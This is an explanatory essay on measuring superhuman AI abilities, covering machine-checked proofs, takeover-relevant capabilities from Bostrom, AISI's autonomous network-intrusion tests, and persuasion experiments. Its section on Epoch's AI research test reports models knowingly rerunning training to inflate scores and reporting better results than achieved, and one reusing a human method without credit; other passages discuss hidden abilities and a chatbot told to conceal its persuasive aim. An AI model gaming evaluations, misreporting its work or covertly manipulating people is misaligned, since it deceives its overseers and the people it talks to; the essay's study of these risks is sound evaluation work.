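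Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to praise it. But he also gave up some of the credit for solving the most famous problem in his field, which makes his account more believable. Lean can't confirm his account, because it checks the finished proof and not how anyone found it. The proof is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together, but it doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone, or that another mathematician could have found it with Claude.

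OpenAI's models seem to have needed less guidance than Claude. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had worked with Claude for months.

### How alien are the proofs?

In October OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, finding approximate answers even slightly better than those from standard methods is NP-hard. This means that no fast method can find them unless a huge range of other hard problems also have fast solutions.

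For example, suppose we want to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best split. The proof shows that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). This suggests that the model did more than combine familiar methods, and that the new idea was clear enough for a specialist to recognise soon after the release. Like AlphaGo's move 37, the construction was new to experts, but its novelty didn't show that it worked.

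The Riemann proof is harder to read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares it with two other recent AI-assisted proofs, one of which has a version written for people. He ranks the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of the three because it exists only in Lean. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

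But the methods aren't alien. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work in two established fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 parts and finds that the difficulty lies in a single estimate about primes. The rest of the argument derives the hypothesis from that estimate by well-understood steps.

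Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable version with help from three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and had a large gap in the middle. It derives the hypothesis from the hard estimate, but the estimate depends on 13 assumptions that Rubinstein hasn't yet proved in ordinary mathematical language.

Some of the strangeness came from how Alpöge presented the proof. He first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and gave the real length as 60,000 pages. Sernau's rewrite shows that most of the Lean code was unnecessary.

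This evidence suggests that mathematicians can already follow the outline and will probably come to understand much of the rest. They have had only two weeks, and Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. It is too early to say whether anyone will find a simple reason why such a long chain of theta lifts works. If nobody does, that part of the proof will remain alien to mathematicians even though it is correct.

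Mathematicians can use the theorem before they understand the proof. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers the form that Miller needed. For a 100-digit number, the test has to try values up to about 106,000, and if none of them shows that the number is composite, the proof now guarantees that it is prime. Another fast test was proved correct in 2002, but it is slower in practice.

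Using a proof's methods on other problems requires more understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should provide this understanding and be something people can share, follow and learn from. This describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but using it to score machines would bring back a human ceiling, because a theorem that a machine proved by an argument too long for any person to grasp would count as unproved.

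### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement has the intended meaning. Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a version stated for natural numbers is false unless it excludes 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

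No one could prove that false version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally defined a zeta function with no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true of it, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

This is very unlikely to have happened with Alpöge's proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis fits in a couple of lines, and experts had examined it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to suit their argument.

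Other cases are less secure. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Another company's AI has proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. The definitions behind its formal statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

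A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs don't correspond. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can replace a faulty argument with a sound one.

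Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem matters. It would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would make little direct difference to weather forecasts or climate models. Tao was more interested in the further advances that work on the problem could lead to, and worried that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of such advances.

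Proofs are also hard to turn into a measure of ability. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes work, called the result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But a chess engine can play thousands of games and get a rating, whereas a proof checker gives one yes or no for each proof. If two systems both prove the Riemann hypothesis, the checker can't show which is the better mathematician. We could give both harder problems, but the main sign of an unsolved problem's difficulty is how long people have failed to solve it.

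A proof shows even less about abilities outside mathematics. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could still be bad at planning a project or reading a map, and we would have to test those abilities separately.

### Why few fields have such a checker

A mathematical statement can be completely precise, and whether a proof is valid depends only on rules everyone agreed on beforehand. Checking a proof can also be much quicker than finding it. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, about six weeks before he released the proof that con-leche checked in just over three minutes. Making this kind of checking possible took years of work. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines and still lacks many of the definitions mathematicians need.

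Outside pure mathematics, computer programs come closest to allowing this kind of machine-checked proof. De Moura describes how Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, then used a verification tool to prove that the new version followed the same method. But such a proof only shows that a program does what its specification requires. For most software, such as a web browser, nobody has written down everything it should and shouldn't do.

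In most other fields, the answer depends on facts that no set of rules contains. Software can calculate that a bridge will hold if its steel is strong enough, but someone has to test the steel. Doctors can't prove from axioms that a drug prevents heart attacks, so they have to give it to patients and wait. People don't agree on the rules for moral advice, and human judges may miss merits they don't understand. Generals can fully test a plan only by using it against an enemy who reacts, and they can't fight the same war again to see whether another plan would have worked better.

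## Hacking tests and the tracking of dangerous capabilities

How dangerous an AI system could be depends on what it can achieve when people are trying to stop it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", in which a project or machine has a large enough lead in technology and other resources to take complete control of the world.

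A short head start could give one project a decisive advantage if AI improves very quickly. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI systems double in ability every six months, the leader's system is twice as good as the rival's. If they double every week, the same head start amounts to 26 doublings, or a factor of about 67 million. Bostrom therefore thinks a decisive advantage is much more likely if progress is sudden. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that a single project is unlikely to pull so far ahead, because useful innovations spread through the economy as people sell and copy them. Measuring the gap between the leading systems, including when both are well beyond human level, would help settle the question.

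### Six abilities that could produce a lead

Bostrom lists six abilities that could give a machine this kind of power. The last column of the table adds examples of results that would reveal each one.

| Ability | What the system does well | A result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improves AI systems, including itself | A training method better than any known one |
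| Strategizing | Plans towards distant goals despite opposition | Victory in a long contest with capable rivals |
| Social manipulation | Understands and persuades people | People doing what the system wanted |
| Hacking | Finds and exploits flaws in computer systems | Control of a protected network |
| Technology research | Designs advanced technologies | A new device or weapon that works |
| Economic productivity | Does valuable mental work | Large profits |

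None of these abilities requires a machine to resemble a person. A program could take over a power grid whether or not its messages sound human. Social manipulation comes closest to requiring it, because posing as a person can help a machine deceive people, but people may also follow advice they know comes from a machine.

A machine does not necessarily need all six. Bostrom suspects that mastering any one of them would take something close to general intelligence, but he allows that a specialised engineering AI might excel at technology research and lack other skills completely. He also argues that a system good enough at improving AI could use that ability to acquire the other five.

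### Thresholds defined by effects

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets capability thresholds, or levels of ability that require stronger precautions. They define these thresholds mostly by the effects a model could have.

OpenAI says a model reaches its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find flaws that the makers don't know about in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

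Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, a model would cross the higher threshold for AI research if it could help AI advance as much in one year as the field did in an average two years between 2018 and 2024.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for a model that can do all the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at a similar cost, and another for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google does not list its Gemini 4 Argon model as having reached either level.

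The research-team threshold sets a human team's work as the minimum, so a model that did that work in an afternoon, by methods no researcher would recognise, would also cross it.

Effects like these can be hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed Anthropic's evidence on automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a good deal of private data, but the two organisations could still disagree because it is hard to know how fast a company's research would have gone without its models.

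Hacking is easier to test, because an intruder either gains control of a system or doesn't.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

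The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has separate systems of Windows accounts for the company's office, its network managers and its researchers, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines checks for signs of an attack. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

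Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no account in the company's Windows systems. AISI told it to take control of the research section by obtaining the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, which an intruder can often use in place of the password itself, but gave no instructions on how to do this.

AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. The models had to form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

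The table combines Zorz's figures with those of Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. An attacker could run many of them at once, which no team of human experts could do for that money.

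Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results show what the models can do, and not what members of the public can get them to do.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
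- A mistake in setting up a router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result, because it let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete. Nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without the mistake. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut available and failed every time, so the rest of the task was still hard.

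Other conditions may have held the models back. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. The simulated network also had no real employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that intruders often find in real companies.

The test is therefore strong evidence that these models can do original security research and break into a carefully designed network that nobody is watching. It is much weaker evidence that they could break into the network of a bank with security staff on duty all night. Constantin reports that AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both models meet its Critical threshold.

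A Turing test would miss almost all of this, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra might do equally well at small talk.

### Tests that fill up

An outcome measure scores a result regardless of who or what achieved it. Outcome measures have no ceiling at human level, but each test has its own ceiling, set by the difficulty of the task. Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't show further improvement.

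This happened within eight months in AISI's tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Until then, the number of steps completed had been a useful score. On a fixed budget, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year and a half later, averaged 9.8.

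The first version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten tries. A newer version completed it in six out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also succeeded three times in ten on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

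Success rates on Zero Energy can't rank the two Astra models. Even 12 wins out of 12 don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is perfectly reliable, since a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time would win 12 in a row about 7 percent of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 36 percent of the time and 39 percent of the money that the other needed, a large improvement that a pass-or-fail score would hide. Time and cost will also stop distinguishing models eventually, because every attack takes some minimum number of steps.

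Testers can make a test harder once a model reaches the top score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. It scored 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, which leaves room to measure improvement. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the model is less likely to have read about them in training.

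A test can show large differences between models when their scores are well below the maximum. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 226 hacking challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and Astra solved 86 (38 percent). Astra left 140 challenges unsolved, so the test can still measure improvement in later models.

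The design of Zero Energy shows how such tests can detect skills that their makers lack. Testers have to think of a weak path before they can plant it. Zero Energy has no planted path, so a model can succeed by a route that nobody at AISI had imagined, and the stolen password still proves that it broke in. But if every model fails, testers can't tell whether the network is too hard for today's models or impossible for anyone to break into.

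Adding active defenders would raise the limit further. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the US research organisation RAND, recommends this because models are close to perfect scores on hacking puzzles and may soon reach them on undefended networks. If AI systems did the defending, testers could make the test harder by using a better defender, without building a new network. They could then rate attackers and defenders against each other, much as chess engines are rated.

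The main practical difference between the two kinds of ceiling is that AISI can replace a network that has become too easy, but nobody can recruit human witnesses who are more capable than people. It did, however, take five months to build a network that lasted for a single round of tests.

### Hours of expert work

Human performance is still useful for describing how hard a task is. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, gentic.news reports. That estimate helps a company or a government understand what a model's success means, while knowing that the task has 32 steps doesn't.

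METR uses human working time to build a general scale. It estimates how long skilled people would take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model completes 50 percent of tasks. If a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. The time the model itself takes doesn't affect the score.

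Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists how this figure has grown:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The table ends with a model from early 2026. The scale uses human work as its unit, but human performance doesn't limit the score, so it could in principle continue to months or years of work. Scales of general intelligence that give full marks for matching a person can't measure ability beyond that level.

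Long tasks are hard to find or make. METR (2026) reports that by June, models could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says a complete hacking operation can take an expert weeks or months. Measuring a six-month task directly requires employing an expert for six months, and by the end there may be a newer model to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

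Human hours also can't measure the length of a task that no person could complete. A long horizon doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous. A model that can do a month of routine accounting may be less dangerous than one that can do a day of first-rate hacking, so the scale is most informative when the tasks resemble the harm people worry about.

### AI research as a share of a human gain

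Improving AI is the first ability on Bostrom's list. Epoch AI tested it by asking models to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group measured their results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published this method too recently for the tested models to have seen it.

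The score is the share of the human method's gain that the model's method achieves:

share = (m − b) / (h − b),

where b is the result with the existing method, h is the result with the human invention and m is the result with the model's. Suppose the existing method scores 50 and the human invention scores 60. A model whose method scores 52 gets 20 percent, and one whose method scores 70 gets 200 percent. This score has a human benchmark but no human ceiling, and a model loses nothing by finding a method that no person would have thought of.

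Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised processors, without internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains the rules didn't allow. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

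Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training).

The trick can inflate a score substantially. If the human gain is 10 points and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs of a worthless method will on average look 3 points better than the method is, or about 30 percent of the human gain. A score based on results is therefore reliable only if the results are checked well, and researchers had to examine each submission themselves. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it won't accept a false step no matter how many attempts are made.

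Epoch chose a human method that had worked, but many human projects don't produce one, so the 15 percent doesn't mean that Sol is 15 percent as good as a human researcher. If ten research teams had spent the same number of hours on the task, some might have achieved nothing. A fairer comparison would include those failures. The test also uses only one human method, so it can't show how the models would do on other kinds of research problem.

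Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human method, which made the task different. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original paper, so they still had trouble carrying out a known idea. Epoch will need another discovery that models haven't read about each time it repeats the test of invention.

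This is more demanding than most tests of AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that those tests cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. A model can do very well on them and still be poor at choosing which question to study.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Testers can also discover an ability by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

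Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that, like hash functions, are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A weakness in the mathematics is a faster way to reverse such a calculation than people had thought possible. Someone who claims to have found one for factoring can prove it by producing the primes for a number that someone else has chosen.

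The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected. Anthropic says the weaknesses have always existed, don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. Outsiders therefore can't check the findings or judge how serious the weaknesses are.

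The statement also doesn't specify how much of the work the models did. It credits researchers who were testing models, so a model may have found a weakness after one request, or experts may have guided it for weeks. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the result shows what people and models could do together.

It is still the clearest case of a strategically important ability that no comparison with people could measure. Even in Feigenbaum's test against leading scientists, a machine that explained the weakness would reveal that it was a machine.

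A government that found such a weakness first and kept it secret might read or forge messages that its rivals thought were safe. Its advantage would last until they discovered the problem or changed their cryptography for another reason. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. They have brought forward their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which should shorten the time anyone else has to exploit the weaknesses against them.

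### When a low score is reassuring

Tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, and people who worry about danger need to know both. AISI's tests prove that the Astra models can break into Zero Energy. A failure would have been less conclusive, because the models might still have succeeded with more time, better tools or a different network.

Tests measure only the abilities that testers choose to look for. The goal in Zero Energy was a single password, and Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In RAND's hacking tests, one model built on progress that another had already made against a target, which saved time and money. A test that gives every model a fresh network would miss this. Hacking tests also can't show whether a model could design a dangerous biological virus, and nobody has a good test of long-term strategy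 against determined opponents.

A system may also perform below its ability. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

METR examined that assessment in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. METR was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so fuller access might have made METR more or less confident.

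To argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, evaluators need an upper limit on those abilities. A test can provide one only if the model fails some of it because it lacks the ability. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to establish such a limit quickly. The model still made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, but METR couldn't set an upper limit from the results and said it would need more hard tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

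## Persuasion, where passing for human is part of the danger

A program can break into a network without seeming human, but a romance scam usually fails once the victim realises that their partner is a machine. Impersonating a colleague, or running a thousand fake accounts to make a cause look popular, also depends on people not noticing the deception. For harms like these, a Turing test measures part of the danger directly.

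### Counterfeit people

Dennett had defended the Turing test as a way to end arguments about thinking machines, but he came to fear machines that could pass it. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he called them "counterfeit people" and argued that we must outlaw making them. He claimed that they are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and human freedom (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He feared for freedom because democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed (quoted by a critic in Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History*, 2024). Voters can't give that consent if powerful people, companies and governments can use fake people to mislead them.

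The comparison with money suggests that the harm could spread beyond the people deceived. When forged banknotes are common, shopkeepers have to doubt real ones too. Jones and Bergen (2025) warn in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their paper, that simulated conversations could similarly undermine the value of real ones.

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They also call it an exacting measure of a machine's ability to deceive, since a machine that passes has made the judge believe something false.

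Some of the usual objections to the test don't apply when it is used this way. Trusting a witness because of its slang is a mistake that weakens a test of intelligence, but a fraudster can exploit the same mistake. The human-level ceiling also matters less, because a fraudster's machine only has to seem human enough to avoid suspicion. Experience may not protect people much. Jones and Bergen found no consistent evidence that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were better judges.

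### Seven days of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend people online and then lure them into fake investments. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

In an experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for seven days without knowing that one was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The machine persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18 percent (about four).

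Some volunteers briefly suspected the machine, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. If the test were scored then, the machine's win rate would be only 9 percent, although it had kept up the deception for a week. A Turing test judge knows from the start that one witness is a machine, but fraudsters don't warn their victims, so a low win rate could make a machine look much safer than it is.

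The experiment doesn't show that the machine was a better fraudster than a professional. The sample was small, the partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The experiment also had no group that knew about the machine, so we can't tell how much of its success depended on passing for human.

### Debates and quizzes

People may listen to a machine because it passes for human, but it persuades them only if it changes what they think or do. Researchers can measure this effect directly by comparing people's opinions or choices after different conversations.

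Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81 percent, compared with a human opponent who didn't have them, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 64 percent. The uncertainty range for the increase in odds is about 26 to 161 percent.

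Without personal information, GPT-4's lead over people was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 beat people when it had the information, but not that the information was the reason.

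Participants in these debates took GPT-4 for a person only about 25 percent of the time, while they recognised real people as human 52 percent of the time. A test that scored resemblance to humans would have ranked the people well ahead of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was more persuasive.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with human persuaders who earned money for success. In the first experiment, which had 1,242 participants, some people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. The persuaders, human or AI, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which could be right or wrong.

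| What the persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a paid person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6 percent | 85.1 percent |
| The wrong answer | 45.7 percent | 35.4 percent |

People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. That fell to 62 percent when a person tried to mislead them and to 55 percent when Claude did.

Claude's overall lead was about 13 points on the first question, but it shrank by about a point with each further question. Quiz takers followed Claude less after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed confident in the right one. They didn't become warier of human persuaders in the same way. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders from the first experiment only when arguing for wrong answers. A machine's lead over people therefore depends on the model, and a single short conversation may exaggerate it.

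### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Jones and Bergen used the same version in their Turing test, where its win rate was about the same as ELIZA's. The political experiment didn't include ELIZA, but ELIZA mostly turns a user's words into questions, so it could hardly have argued for a policy.

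The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. The researchers believe that the two versions are the same size and differ only in the further training OpenAI gave them. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Using personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

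Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. But when conversations contained more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

Jones and Bergen's chats were short and mostly small talk, which left little room for persuasion. Two machines could seem equally human in such a chat even if one could argue far better than the other.

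### More humanlike and less persuasive

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with increasingly skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

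| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over these coached debaters comes from one experiment, while its other leads combine several.

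The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, people rated it 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale. But it moved their opinions 4.2 points less, which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

The AI probably lost its lead because it could make fewer arguments. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't separate the two effects. Either way, the AI had to give up a superhuman ability in order to seem more human, much as Turing's machine had to slow down its arithmetic. A disguised machine could still be dangerous, because this one persuaded as well as elite debaters did, and software can hold thousands of conversations at once.

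The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation. A campaign with the best model might gain a strategic advantage, but it would probably have to reach people shortly before a vote or talk to them repeatedly.

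### When people know they are talking to a machine

If these models were persuasive only because people took them for human, labeling their messages as AI-written should make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with written messages about policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between those labeled as written by an AI, those labeled as written by a human and those without a label.

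In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The conversations took place shortly before 2 August 2026, when European Union law began requiring chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

| What people saw | Average change in opinion |
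|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people little new information, because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who mistake a chatbot for a human, but it shows that a chatbot can change minds when nearly everyone knows it is an AI.

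Revealing the chatbot's aim halved its effect. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide that it was trying to persuade, so the experiment can't show which part of the notice made people wary. Warnings may work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with an AI that flattered them. Warnings about the flattery made the AI seem less objective, but had only a limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

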